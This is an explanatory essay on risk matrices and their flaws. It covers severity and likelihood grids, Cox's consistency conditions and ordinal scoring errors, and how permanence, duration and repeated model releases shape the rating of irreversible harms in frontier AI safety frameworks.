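# Risk matrices in frontier AI safety frameworks and the treatment of irreversible harm

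## How risks are rated, and what makes a harm irreversible

A risk matrix is a grid with categories of likelihood on one axis and categories of severity on the other, and the cell where the two meet gives a risk its rating. Engineers, hospitals, banks and armies use these grids to decide which hazards to deal with first and which to accept. Companies that build advanced AI systems, and the governments that regulate them, now also weigh risks by likelihood and severity, though they seldom draw a grid. Some of the harms that worry them could be permanent, such as a pandemic started with an engineered pathogen or the loss of human control over AI systems. A rating based on likelihood and severity doesn't record permanence separately. Whether it needs to depends on what "permanent" means and how far the severity category already accounts for it.

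### A risk matrix at work

The US Department of Defense's *System Safety* (2012), better known as MIL-STD-882E, makes a convenient example because its severity scale mentions reversibility outright. Military engineers apply it to hazards in equipment, infrastructure and software, from design through to disposal. An amended text, the Air Force's *Standard Practice System Safety* (2023), is the current version. Engineers begin by placing each hazard in one of four severity categories. These are the 2012 definitions, and a hazard belongs in a row if it meets any one of the descriptions there:

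| Category | People | Environment | Money |
|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophic | Death or permanent total disability | Irreversible significant impact | $10 million or more |
| Critical | Permanent partial disability, or injuries that may put three or more people in hospital | Reversible significant impact | $1 million to $10 million |
| Marginal | Injury or illness that costs at least one work day | Reversible moderate impact | $100,000 to $1 million |
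| Negligible | Injury or illness that costs no work day | Minimal impact | Under $100,000 |

Next they judge how likely the mishap is over the life of the item. The levels run from "frequent" down to "improbable", and an appendix offers example figures: frequent starts at one chance in ten, improbable lies below one in a million. (A further level, "eliminated", covers hazards that the engineers have removed altogether.) The two judgements together give the rating:

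| | Catastrophic | Critical | Marginal | Negligible |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frequent | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Probable | High | High | Serious | Medium |
| Occasional | High | Serious | Medium | Low |
| Remote | Serious | Medium | Medium | Low |
| Improbable | Medium | Medium | Medium | Low |

These matrices usually colour each cell by its risk rating, from red for the worst through orange and yellow to green for the mildest. In the Pentagon's system, a higher rating means that a more senior official has to accept the residual risk, the risk left after safeguards are in place.

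Many organisations give each cell a number as well as a colour. They number the categories on each axis and multiply, so a hazard with likelihood 2 and severity 4 scores 8, the same as one with likelihood 4 and severity 2. This roughly imitates expected-value scoring, which ranks risks by probability multiplied by the size of the loss. A 1 percent chance of losing $10 million then ranks equal to a 10 percent chance of losing $1 million, since both come to $100,000. But category numbers are not actual probabilities or losses, and multiplying them introduces mathematical faults of its own. MIL-STD-882E avoids multiplication and assigns a rating to each cell. Its predecessor also ranked the twenty cells from 1 to 20, with an improbable catastrophe at 12 and a frequent but negligible mishap at 13, both of which MIL-STD-882E rates "Medium".

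A significant environmental impact is classed as catastrophic if it is irreversible and critical if it is not. This distinction changes the risk rating only for occasional and remote mishaps, because the catastrophic and critical cells carry the same rating at the frequent, probable and improbable levels. An irreversible but moderate impact fits none of the four descriptions of environmental harm. The earlier edition was narrower, counting irreversible environmental damage as catastrophic only if it was severe and broke a law or regulation.

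### Capability thresholds in place of a grid

A frontier AI safety framework is a company's published policy for assessing and limiting severe risks from its most capable models. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, proposed the idea in 2023, and the first policy appeared that September. METR's comparison of these policies, *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), found that twelve companies had one by December 2025, including Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and Microsoft. The companies often revise their policies. The comparison used version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy, and METR's *Published company policies* now lists version 3.4.

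Nine of the twelve policies relied on capability thresholds, which are levels of model ability that trigger stronger safeguards. One threshold in version 2.2 of Anthropic's policy was the ability to "significantly help" people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Evaluators test the model and compare the results with that description. If the model meets it, the company must tighten its security and controls on use.

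The threshold implicitly covers both axes of the matrix, severity and likelihood. The kind of weapon indicates severity. The phrase about basic technical backgrounds bears on likelihood, since far more people hold a science degree than work in a state weapons programme. But the threshold includes no probability or death toll, and a reader cannot separate the two judgements.

*Safety Frameworks and Standards* (Ziosi, Gealy and colleagues, 2025) compares five company frameworks with international standards for risk management. One of those standards, for medical devices, defines risk as the combination of the probability of a harm and its severity. The company frameworks left the link between probability and severity mostly implicit and gave little explanation of why thresholds were set where they were. Ziosi and colleagues could not tell, for example, whether the top tier for biological weapons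 and the top tier for automated AI research stood for equal levels of risk. In aviation, by contrast, the accepted limit is less than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Permanence may well have influenced the people who chose the AI thresholds, but this is hard to check because a threshold, unlike a risk matrix, has no columns in which to look for it.

### What "irreversible" means

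Researchers who use the word "irreversibility" tend not to define it. In *The concepts of irreversibility and reversibility in research on anthropogenic environmental changes*, Buhr, Lenzi and colleagues (2024) found 91 scientific articles in which reversibility or irreversibility played a substantive role, and about three quarters of them gave no definition. In *The Concept of Irreversibility*, Manson (2007) distinguishes thermodynamic, medical and economic senses of the word, and examines what each applies to and whether it is purely descriptive or also evaluative.

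"Irreversible" means different things in different fields, which matters for anyone rating risks. In thermodynamics, the physics of heat and energy, practically every real process is irreversible, and the term doesn't imply anything bad. A doctor who calls nerve damage irreversible means that no treatment will restore the function. In economics, an irreversible investment is a sunk cost, money that the investor cannot recover, such as spending on advertising. Buhr and colleagues conclude that environmental scientists use "irreversible" as what philosophers call a thick concept, one that both describes and evaluates. It describes a change that cannot be undone, and usually implies that the change is regrettable.

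In *Two Conceptions of Irreversible Environmental Harm* (2008), the legal scholar Cass Sunstein argues that people who worry about irreversible harm have in mind a large, lasting change in conditions for the worse. He is answering an old objection that the concept is empty because time runs one way, which makes every event irreversible. In his example, a man who plays tennis instead of working never gets the afternoon back. Any act is irreversible if it is described narrowly enough, as exactly this act at exactly this time. Such losses, like the loss of a wisdom tooth, are permanent but don't call for special precautions.

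Past events can never be undone, so the test is whether people can get back to a condition they valued. This answer works, but someone has to specify which condition, how soon and at what cost. The current definition from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the UN's climate science body, addresses timing explicitly. As reproduced by Buhr and colleagues, it treats a changed state as irreversible "on a given time scale" if natural recovery takes substantially longer than that. A melted ice sheet may regrow over geological time, but too late to help anyone now living on a coast. An extinct species does not return on any timescale. Buhr and colleagues call the first kind of loss relative irreversibility and the second categorical irreversibility.

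Whether a harm is reversible also depends on cost. Sunstein doubts that a clean line divides the reversible from the irreversible, since a cleared forest can often grow back, at an expense that ranges from modest to prohibitive. *Irreparability as Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2018) counts a loss as irreparable when nothing can restore the earlier state, or when whatever people can do falls short. A workable definition of irreversible harm therefore has to include both losses that nobody can undo and losses that people can undo only at prohibitive cost or after a very long time.

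### Two conceptions, and two distinctions

Beyond the trivial sense of "irreversible", Sunstein finds two distinct concerns. One comes from environmental economics and rests on option value, the value of keeping a choice open. If regulators don't yet know how bad a permanent loss would be but expect to know more later, they have reason to pay something now to keep their options open. The other comes from environmental ethics and rests on uniqueness. Neither money nor another species can replace an extinct species of tiger. Sunstein adds that this does not make the tiger infinitely valuable, since people regularly trade off unique things against ordinary ones and will pay only a limited sum to protect an endangered animal.

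The option-value conception justifies paying a premium for flexibility, and one can at least try to calculate how large that premium should be. The uniqueness conception provides no such figure, but it gives a reason not to treat some losses as ordinary costs. Sunstein thinks climate change fits the option-value conception best and extinction the uniqueness conception. *Irreversibility* (Sunstein, 2010) also applies both conceptions to public health and medicine, so they are not limited to environmental harms.

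Neither conception automatically favours caution, because precautions can be irreversible too. Money spent on cutting emissions is a sunk cost, and a country that turns to nuclear power to cut them takes on different permanent risks. When every option involves an irreversible loss, a rule to avoid the irreversible cannot settle the choice, and one has to compare how likely and how large each loss is.

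The sunk-cost example also shows that irreversible acts differ from irreversible harms. A company that releases a model with open weights publishes its parameters for download and cannot recall the copies. The release is irreversible even if no one ever misuses the model. If a model runs only on the company's own servers, the company can withdraw it within hours, but if someone has already used it to kill people, those deaths are permanent. A safety assessment needs to establish both whether the developer can reverse its decision and whether anyone can repair the damage.

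Whether a harm is recoverable also depends on who has to recover. Every death is irreversible for the person who dies, but a society can recover from most disasters that kill people. Survivors rebuild and often change the building code. An unrecoverable harm is an irreversible harm after which a society cannot regain a comparable position or correct its course. Human extinction is a clear example. A permanent loss of control over AI systems would be another, even if most people were still alive. The catastrophic category on the MIL-STD-882E scale starts at a single death, so a fatal vehicle accident and the end of a civilisation would get the same severity rating. This is acceptable in a standard for military equipment, but it would be a defect in a scale used for risks that include both.

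### Why permanence might deserve weight of its own

Writers disagree about whether irreversibility matters only because it makes a harm more severe. Sunstein takes seriously the view that it does, on which 200 deaths from air pollution are worse than 200 illnesses simply because death is worse than illness. If that is right, a well-made severity scale is enough. Kai Spiekermann, a political philosopher, gives three further reasons in *Irreversible Loss* (2022) for avoiding some permanent losses: prudence about keeping options open, the reasons people have to care about things that will outlast them, and possible duties to future generations. Four considerations should be kept separate when rating risks, because a severity scale captures some of them much better than others.

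The simplest way irreversibility makes a harm worse is by making it last longer. Economists discount future losses to compare them with present ones. At a discount rate of 3 percent a year, a harm that costs $1 million a year amounts to about $4.6 million in today's money if repair takes five years, and about $33 million if the harm lasts forever. The amplifier view is right in this case, because an assessor who counts all the years has already counted the permanence, and adding a further penalty would count it twice.

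Lost information is harder to fit into a risk matrix. Taking a permanent step today means people can't act on what they would have learned by waiting. Economists use the term "quasi-option value" for the extra value of keeping a choice open when information that could change it will arrive. This value depends on what people can expect to learn and when, which neither the likelihood category nor the severity category records.

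A fatal outcome, for a person or a society, also ends every later chance. If a disaster has a 1 percent probability each year and society can recover from it, a century brings one such disaster on average. If society cannot recover, its chance of getting through the century is 0.99^100, or about 37 percent. Later good years cannot make up for the disaster in that case, because there are none. Severity could in principle include that whole lost future, but a scale whose top category starts at $10 million would put it in the same category as a $10 million loss.

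The rating itself may also be wrong. If engineers rate a brake failure as remote and it turns out to be common, accident records will expose the mistake, and they can change both the rating and the brakes. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) point out in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that older high-risk industries built up their safety practices by learning from accidents, and that irreversible or global harms from AI could remove that feedback. With an irreversible harm, the event that revealed the wrong rating would already have done permanent damage. Near misses and smaller incidents can supply some of the missing evidence, but only for harms that first occur in a smaller form.

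## How risk matrices misrank risks

Engineers can judge the likelihood and severity of two hazards correctly and still rank them in the wrong order, because sorting hazards into cells throws information away. A small example shows how. Let probability and loss each run from 0 to 1, with 1 as the worst loss on the scale. Divide each axis into five equal bins, number the bins 1 to 5, and score each hazard by multiplying its two bin numbers:

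| | Probability | Loss | Bin numbers | Score | Expected loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk A | 0.21 | 0.41 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 0.086 |
| Risk B | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1 and 5 | 5 | 0.188 |

Someone who works through the list in order of score deals with A first, although B has more than twice the expected loss. The two probabilities are nearly the same but fall on either side of the 0.2 boundary, so A's likelihood number is double B's. B's loss is 2.4 times A's, but its severity number is only about 1.7 times A's (5 compared with 3).

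"Misranking" here means ranking risks in a different order than their expected values would. Critics of risk matrices generally use this standard, though people who want to give permanent harm extra weight may not accept it. But they would object to this ranking even more strongly, because B also has the near-maximum loss.

### What a consistent matrix has to look like

In *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, Cox (2008) worked out the mathematical limits on how far careful design can prevent such errors. Eight to Late's blog post *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management* explains his argument step by step. Cox sets three conditions for a matrix whose colours are supposed to reflect probability multiplied by loss.

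Weak consistency requires every risk in a red cell to be larger than every risk in a green one, but places no condition on the colours in between. A red cell therefore cannot share an edge with a green one. Suppose that the central cell of the five-bin grid, with probability and loss both between 0.4 and 0.6, is green, and that the next cell along, with losses between 0.6 and 0.8, is red. A hazard with a probability of 0.59 and a loss of 0.59 is then green, with an expected loss of 0.35. A hazard with a probability of 0.41 and a loss of 0.61 is red, with an expected loss of only 0.25.

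Weak consistency also rules out red cells in the lowest band on either axis. The lowest likelihood band includes probabilities close to zero, and a hazard with a probability of 0.01 has an expected loss of at most 0.01, however severe it is. Many hazards in the green corner of the grid have a larger expected loss.

Cox's betweenness condition requires a hazard to pass through an intermediate colour on its way from green to red if its likelihood and severity both rise gradually. This rules out two-by-two grids, because a hazard can move directly from the green cell to the red one through the point where all four cells meet.

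Consistent colouring is based on the idea that equal risks should get the same colour. No grid can fully achieve this, because the combinations of probability and loss that give the same expected loss form a curve, which straight cell edges cannot follow. For example, a probability of 0.2 with a loss of 0.9, 0.3 with 0.6, and 0.6 with 0.3 all give an expected loss of 0.18. Cox therefore applies the rule only to the extreme colours. A cell is green if its risks overlap with those in other green cells and never reach those in red ones, and the reverse holds for red. Cells whose risks overlap with both take an intermediate colour.

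Together, the conditions require every cell in the lowest likelihood band and the lowest severity band to be green, and they allow no red cells in the next band up on either axis. With three colours, they permit exactly one colouring of a three-by-three grid (five green cells, three yellow and one red) and one of a four-by-four grid (seven green, five yellow and four red).

A hazard in the lowest likelihood band is therefore green even if its severity is the worst on the scale. On the four-by-four grid with equal bins, a hazard with a probability of 0.24 and a loss of 0.99 is green, with an expected loss of 0.238. One with a probability of 0.26 and a loss of 0.26 is yellow, with an expected loss of 0.068. So the only colouring that meets all of Cox's conditions can rank a severe hazard below a mild one with less than a third of its expected loss, because the conditions guarantee only that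 red hazards have higher expected losses than green ones.

The Pentagon's matrix in MIL-STD-882E passes part of this test. No "High" cell touches a "Low" one or lies in the lowest two bands of either axis. But the matrix rates an improbable catastrophe "Medium", where Cox's theorem requires green, the lowest rating. The Pentagon's rating may well be the better one, because Cox's severity axis ends at a maximum loss, whereas the standard's catastrophic category has no upper limit. Even a very improbable mishap in that category can therefore have a large expected loss.

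### Why rare, severe harms are the hard case

Even a correctly coloured matrix is imprecise. Cox found that typical matrices can correctly and unambiguously compare only a small fraction of randomly chosen pairs of hazards, perhaps less than 10 percent. Very different risks can get the same rating, which Cox calls range compression, and the matrix then can't be used to decide which to deal with first.

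A more serious problem arises when likelihood and severity are negatively correlated, meaning that the more severe hazards tend to be the less likely ones. Cox's phrase for matrices in this situation is "worse than useless", because a random ranking can do better. The public health researchers Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu (2015), in *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?*, explain the example behind this claim. It uses a two-by-two grid that rates a hazard low if its frequency and severity are both low, high if both are high, and medium otherwise. The hazards all lie on a straight line:

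frequency = z − severity

If every hazard's frequency and severity add up to 0.75, and the boundary between low and high is 0.5 on both scales, a hazard with a severity of 0.6 has a frequency of 0.15. It rates medium and has an expected loss of 0.09. A hazard with a severity of 0.4 has a frequency of 0.35, so it rates low, but its expected loss is higher, at 0.14. The matrix misranks every such pair, because all the medium hazards have an expected loss below 0.125 and all the low ones have an expected loss of at least 0.125. Ranking the hazards at random would get half of these pairs right on average.

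Real lists of hazards tend to have this negative correlation, and Vatanpour and colleagues see risk management as a cause, because it makes serious hazards rarer. A hazard that was both frequent and catastrophic would usually have stopped the activity or forced a redesign. Few people record hazards that are both rare and trivial. The remaining hazards range from frequent nuisances to rare disasters.

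How often the reversal happens in practice is less clear. Vatanpour and colleagues looked for it in Canadian data from 1987 to 1996 on twelve infections that can be transmitted by blood transfusion. Frequency and severity had a strong negative correlation (−0.81), yet the matrix ranked the real infections correctly, with those rated medium having larger calculated risks than those rated low. The matrix did show range compression, since its low category included risks from 0.003 to 3, a thousandfold spread.

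The researchers found a reversal only after adding four invented hazards that fitted the statistical pattern of the real ones. Two of these rated medium with estimated risks of 0.21 and 0.5, while a real infection with an estimated risk of 10 rated low. This is fairly weak evidence that reversals are common. The severity figures, which ran from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV, were also the researchers' own judgements, and different figures would have changed the calculated risks. A negative correlation makes worse-than-random rankings possible but not certain.

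### Scores that depend on how the categories are numbered

Category numbers are ordinal, meaning they rank categories without measuring the distances between them. A 4 need not be twice as bad as a 2, but multiplying the numbers assumes that it is. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) lists this kind of arithmetic among 24 problems with risk matrices and argues for dropping them. Wolters Kluwer, a business software vendor, gives an example from British aviation guidance in which the scores imply that a "remote" and "hazardous" event is twice as risky as an "improbable" and "major" one, although nothing in the category definitions supports that ratio.

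The error ranks rare, severe hazards too low relative to moderate ones. In most matrices each category is several times larger than the one below, as with the tenfold steps in the military standard's money column. Suppose that both axes go up in fivefold steps, so the relative sizes of the five categories are 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. A hazard in the lowest likelihood category and the highest severity category then has a relative expected loss of 1 × 625 = 625. A hazard in the middle category on both axes has the same expected loss, 25 × 25 = 625, but multiplying the category numbers gives the first hazard a score of 5 and the second a score of 9. Even a hazard in likelihood category 2 and severity category 3 scores 6, higher than the rare, severe hazard, although its expected loss is only a fifth as large.

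Multiplying the category numbers for likelihood and severity favours middling hazards over those that are extreme on one axis, because two numbers with a fixed sum have their largest product when they are equal. It ranks both frequent, trivial hazards and rare, catastrophic ones too low, but underranking the catastrophic ones is the more serious mistake.

Even the direction of the numbering can change a ranking. *Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), in the trade magazine JPT, summarises a review by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of 30 oil and gas papers that promoted risk matrices as best practice. Five of the papers gave the lowest numbers to the worst hazards, and the others gave them the highest. If the numbering for risks A and B is reversed, A gets 4 for likelihood and 3 for severity, a score of 12, while B gets 5 and 1,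 a score of 5. Low scores now mark the worst hazards, so B moves ahead of A. Oil IT Journal's *Fatal flaws in risk matrix* describes a drilling example of Bratvold's in which ascending scores put "severe losses" ahead of preventing a blowout, and reversing the scale changed the order.

Category boundaries are similarly arbitrary. Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel found that changing the width of the categories also changed the ranking, except when they numbered severity in ascending order. Ascending numbers don't always prevent this, though. The table above uses them, and moving one likelihood boundary from 0.20 to 0.18 raises risk B's score from 5 to 10.

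Organisations also disagree about whether to multiply severity by likelihood. *The Trouble With Risk Matrices* (Wall, 2011) reproduces a US Army matrix that weights severity at 0.6 and likelihood at 0.4. Wall's formula multiplies the weighted scores, but the figures in the Army's cells are sums. Adding the weighted scores ranks an unlikely catastrophe, at 3.2, above a likely and serious event, at 3.0. Multiplying the unweighted category numbers reverses the order, with 8 for the catastrophe and 9 for the serious event. Weighting the numbers before multiplying would not change that order, because it scales every product by the same factor.

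Wall found no stated reason for the weights, and argues that these grids also lack something more basic, the decision-maker's own preferences. Probability and outcome don't determine how much a decision-maker wants to avoid each outcome, so the colours and scores mean little unless they are based on those preferences. An organisation could deliberately give permanent harms more weight. But if multiplication accidentally lowers the scores of rare, severe hazards, the matrix already includes a preference, probably one that nobody chose.

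### What people do with the grid

People who fill in a matrix add their own errors. *Risk Matrix Input Data Biases* (Smith, 2009) found in industry data that assessors tended to put likelihood near the middle of the scale and to rate consequences too high. Eight to Late's *On the limitations of scoring methods for risk analysis* reports that the consultant Douglas Hubbard found that three quarters of answers on a five-point scale were a 3 or a 4. Putting likelihood near the middle would make a very rare hazard look more likely than it is. But Wall cites research in which people treated probabilities below about 5 percent as zero, which would make such a hazard look less likely than it is, so the net bias for rare catastrophes could be in either direction.

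Few researchers have tested how well people read a finished matrix. In *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021) ran two randomised online experiments with members of the British public. In the first, 1,426 people saw hypothetical flood risks in one of four formats: a standard matrix with rectangular cells, one with square cells, one whose cells grew larger towards the high end of each axis, or a short paragraph of text. They then answered 18 questions that required them to compare risks, such as which of two risks had the larger reduction in likelihood.

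On average, people got between 7.2 and 7.8 of the 18 questions right with every format. The standard matrix did not do statistically significantly better than the paragraph of text. Only the matrix with growing cells beat the text, and its advantage was small.

The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, tested how the categories were numbered. One group saw categories labelled 1 to 5, and the other saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625. The researchers told both groups that each step meant a fivefold increase. Participants with the ordinary labels averaged 7.61 correct answers out of 18, while those with the geometric labels averaged 10.39. Some of that gain came from a set of questions asking how many times likelier one risk was than another, which participants could answer by reading the geometric labels on the axis. The geometric labels still had a clear advantage when the researchers excluded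 those questions.

People who know that a scale is geometric still tend to treat 1, 2, 3, 4, 5 as evenly spaced, which is the same mistake as multiplying the numbers. Professionals may do better, since the participants were mostly new to risk matrices and those with experience did comparatively well with the standard format. Each grid also showed only one or two hazards, whereas a real one may hold dozens, and matrices are meant to help people compare many hazards at a glance.

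Colour can also bias decisions. *Can you use risk matrices to make rational decisions?*, a leaflet by Sutherland and Protopopescu from a Cambridge research centre, describes studies by Proto and colleagues (2023) that compared the usual one-colour cells with cells split between two colours. People tended to favour moving a risk from one colour to another, and this bias was most likely in highly numerate people, who are also the most likely to use risk matrices. The leaflet recommends leaving colour out when the aim is to inform people rather than persuade them.

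Favouring projects that change a hazard's colour can waste a lot of effort. On Cox's four-by-four grid, cutting a hazard's probability from 0.51 to 0.49 when the loss is 0.51 moves it from red to yellow but reduces the expected loss by only 0.01. Cutting the probability from 0.99 to 0.76 when the loss is 0.99 reduces the expected loss by 0.23, but the hazard stays red. Anyone choosing between the two projects by colour will pick the first, which reduces the expected loss by about a twentieth as much as the second.

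### What better design can repair

The easiest fix is to replace the labels 1 to 5 with numbers that grow at the same rate as the underlying categories. This reduces the reading error that Sutherland and colleagues measured and corrects the arithmetic, since the product of two such labels gives the right relative size, at least to the nearest category. It does not fix range compression or the placement of boundaries. Many users would also have to get used to the new labels, since 42 percent of participants preferred the ordinary labels and 35 percent the geometric ones.

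E. S. Levine proposed logarithmic axes in 2012 to remedy range compression. Each category then covers values a fixed number of times higher than the category below, which suits hazards whose probabilities range from one in ten to one in a million. The designer can also add category numbers instead of multiplying them, because adding the logarithms of two quantities is equivalent to multiplying the quantities. With fivefold steps, the rare, severe hazard in categories 1 and 5 and the middling hazard in categories 3 and 3 correctly get the same total, 6.

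The remaining errors are then bounded. If two hazards' totals differ by two or more, their order is correct. If the totals differ by one, the lower-rated hazard can still be the larger, but by less than a factor of five. Hazards with equal totals can differ by up to a factor of 25. An evenly spaced scale that starts at zero has no such bound, because its lowest band includes both moderately small and extremely small probabilities.

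But the limit holds only if every category has both a lower and an upper bound, and the end categories of real scales often lack one. The UK Ministry of Defence's *Safety Risk Matrices* requires each axis to span the full range of possible outcomes, and an open-ended category is the easy way to comply. The lowest likelihood category in the UK's National Risk Register, the government's public list of threats to the country, covers everything below one chance in 500, so a probability of one in a thousand gets the same rating as one in a million. A rare catastrophe usually falls in an open-ended category on both axes, so logarithmic scales help least with the hazards that Cox's criticism most concerns.

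They also don't solve the problem of negative correlation. If hazards become proportionally rarer as they become more severe, they all have the same total, and the matrix cannot separate them. Levine accepted this, and Vatanpour and colleagues quote his conclusion that for such hazards matrices are "often uninformative and occasionally misleading".

Drinking-water planners in Alberta, Canada, fix the problem differently. They assign numerical values to frequency and consequence beforehand and use a formula to place each hazard in the matrix. Vatanpour and colleagues think this probably prevents worse-than-random rankings, provided the assigned values are sound. Replacing the cells with continuous axes and plotting each hazard as a point would remove both range compression and the arbitrary boundaries. But it would require a numerical estimate for every hazard, and people often defend matrices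 by arguing that such estimates are scarce or don't exist.

Wall responds to that defence by arguing that experts who can place a hazard in a cell would be more useful helping to build a quantitative model. This is convincing for earthquakes, since geologists have records of their frequency and strength. It is less convincing for a harm that has never happened, because the model's inputs would be guesses too. Writing the guesses down as numbers still lets other people see and dispute them.

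Defenders also say that matrices are meant to start a discussion, not to calculate anything. Vatanpour and colleagues roughly agree. They oppose abandoning matrices entirely, because building one can get staff talking about what might go wrong and how well prepared they are, and they want the results to inform decisions without determining them. This view has some merit, although Thomas, Bratvold and Bickel could find no published study showing that matrices improve risk-management decisions. The defence works for a workshop where people argue over which cell a hazard belongs in and then reconsider what to do, but not for the Pentagon's system, where the rating determines how senior an official must be to accept the risk.

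## How scores lose the permanence of a harm

A risk matrix can give a permanent harm the same rating as a temporary one, even when it has logarithmic axes, sensible colours and accurate estimates, which prevent many of the ranking errors that Cox described. The matrix only sorts the likelihoods and severities that people enter, and an assessor may have left permanence out of those estimates.

### Severity scales that stop too early

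Suppose the top category of a severity scale is "50 deaths or more". A hazard with a 10 percent chance of killing 60 people belongs there, and so does one with a 0.1 percent chance of killing 60 million. Within that category they can be ranked only by likelihood, so the hazard that threatens 60 people ranks first, even though its expected toll is 6 deaths and the other's is 60,000. If both cells have the same colour, the two hazards get the same rating despite that difference.

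Recolouring the cells can't fix this, because the assessor has given both hazards the same severity score. The problem is worse if losses are fat-tailed, meaning that extreme outcomes are rare but large enough to dominate the average. Most of the expected loss may then lie in the open-ended category, where every loss gets the same score.

Designers can add six more tenfold categories to separate 60 from 60 million, which differ by a factor of a million. *Climate Endgame*, a 2022 paper on worst-case climate scenarios, has separate terms for the loss of a tenth of the world's population, the loss of a quarter, and human extinction. A severity scale with those grades would at least separate extinction from other very large disasters.

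A longer scale of death tolls still measures the size of a disaster, not whether anyone can recover from it. Extinction would kill only 11 percent more people than a disaster that killed nine in ten. If the survivors of that disaster could rebuild, the two outcomes would differ mostly in the centuries afterwards, which a count of immediate deaths leaves out. A permanent loss of control over AI systems might kill few people at first, in which case it would rank near the bottom of the scale.

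Removing the upper limit causes a different problem. Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, apply safety engineering methods to advanced AI. They point out that if releasing a model had even a negligible chance of causing an existential catastrophe, the severity would appear infinite. Infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still infinity, so a one-in-ten chance of catastrophe would get the same score as a one-in-a-trillion chance, and safeguards that cut the risk from the first to the second would seem to achieve nothing.

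Feakins and colleagues avoid this problem by using a British rule that developers should reduce a risk until further effort would be grossly disproportionate to the improvement. The rule helps developers decide when to stop reducing a risk, but it doesn't give them a severity figure. A very large finite figure would still let them rank risks, although someone would have to justify the number.

### Losses that last

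How long a harm lasts can matter more than how bad it is in any one year. A loss of 10 a year for three years, in millions of dollars or any other unit, totals 30. The same loss for ever has no finite total unless the assessor discounts future years. At a discount rate r, a permanent loss of L a year has a present value of

L / r

A permanent loss of 10 a year therefore has a present value of about 333 at a discount rate of 3 percent and 143 at 7 percent. An assessor who counts only first-year damage would enter 10 for both the three-year loss and the permanent one. A 2026 research agenda, *Advancing Systemic Risk Assessment for Complex, Interdependent Systems*, adds "Over what timeframe?" to the usual questions about what can go wrong, how likely it is and what the consequences are. An assessor who has to answer that question will notice that the first-year score leaves out later damage.

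Once the assessor has entered 333 for the permanent loss, the expected value accounts for irreversibility without extra points. A 2 percent chance of that loss gives an expected loss of 6.7, more than double the 2.8 for a 10 percent chance of the three-year loss.

How much the permanence adds depends heavily on the discount rate:

| Loss of 10 a year | No discounting | 3 percent | 7 percent |
|---|---|---|---|
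| For 3 years | 30 | 28 | 26 |
| For 50 years | 500 | 257 | 138 |
| For ever | No finite total | 333 | 143 |
| For ever, starting 50 years later | No finite total | 76 | 5 |

At a discount rate of 7 percent, a permanent loss counts as only about 4 percent worse than the same loss lasting 50 years. If the permanent loss starts 50 years from now, it ranks far below a three-year loss that starts now. Some people who complain that expected value ignores permanence may be objecting to the discount rate. That objection needs a different remedy, because adding a separate score for reversibility would not change the discount rate.

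The formula also holds the loss constant at 10 a year. The annual loss grows if people come to value the lost thing more as they get richer or as substitutes disappear. If it grows by 2 percent a year and the discount rate is 3 percent, the present value is 10 / (0.03 − 0.02) = 1,000, three times the earlier figure. Including this growth is one way to give Sunstein's unique losses, such as an extinct species of tiger, more weight within ordinary cost-benefit arithmetic. Whether future deaths should be discounted like future money is a separate ethical question, and anyone who chooses r implicitly takes a position on it.

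### Risks that people take repeatedly

An assessor can also lose permanence by assessing too small a unit. AI companies release one model after another, and a rating for each release says little about the risk of the whole series. Let p be the probability that a single release leads to ruin, meaning a loss that ends the series for good. The chance of getting through one release is 1 − p. If the releases are independent, the chance of getting through n of them is (1 − p)^n, so the probability of ruin somewhere along the way is

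1 − (1 − p)^n

If each release carries a 1 percent risk, the risk over 20 releases is 1 − 0.99^20, or about 18 percent. In the example figures for the Pentagon's matrix, 18 percent counts as "frequent" but 1 percent doesn't. The Pentagon partly avoids the problem because its engineers judge likelihood over the whole life of an item. This works for a vehicle that stays in service for thirty years, but less well for AI models, because companies replace them quickly and each successor starts with a fresh assessment.

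The risk limit for each release has to be much lower than the limit for the whole series. To keep the total risk over 20 releases to 1 percent, each release could carry a risk of only about 0.05 percent. If the risk per release never falls, then however small it is above zero, the chance of avoiding the harm shrinks towards zero as releases continue.

Developers may learn from each release and lower p for the next one. More capable models may also be more dangerous, which would raise it. The total is sensitive to which effect wins:

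| Risk per release, starting at 1 percent | Risk of ruin over 20 releases |
|---|---|
| Halves each time | 2 percent |
| Falls by a tenth each time | 8 percent |
| Stays the same | 18 percent |
| Rises by a tenth each time | 44 percent |

The independence assumption also matters. Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that every model shares a hidden flaw, that the flaw would give each release a 10 percent risk of ruin, and that without it there is no risk. The first release still has an average risk of 1 percent, but the risk over 20 releases is only about 9 percent, because there is a 90 percent chance that the flaw doesn't exist and every release is safe. Each safe release is also evidence against the flaw. After 20 of them, the probability of the flaw has dropped from 10 percent to about 1.3 percent, which lowers p even though nothing has been made safer.

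Even a well-estimated p covers only ruin caused by a single event. *From a false sense of safety to resilience under uncertainty*, a 2024 paper on policy for complex systems, notes that such systems can fail irreversibly in several ways besides the accumulation of repeated risks. A society might transfer decisions to AI systems in many small steps, each easily reversible at the time, and later find that it can no longer reverse the overall transfer. An assessor who rated each step separately would be right to call it minor and reversible, so catching this kind of harm requires assessing the whole sequence.

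### What expected value leaves out

Even when a score counts the full duration of a harm and uses a sensible unit of assessment, it usually describes only one action, such as releasing a model now, and leaves out the option to wait and decide later.

Suppose that releasing a model brings a benefit of 10, with a 10 percent chance that a hidden flaw causes a permanent loss of 80. The expected value of releasing it is 10 − 8 = 2. Never releasing it is worth zero, so an assessor who compares only these two options will recommend release. Now suppose that a year of testing would show for certain whether the flaw exists, and that the delay would cut the benefit to 9. The developer would then release the model only if it had no flaw, which is 90 percent likely, so waiting is worth 0.9 × 9 = 8.1, compared with 2 for releasing now.

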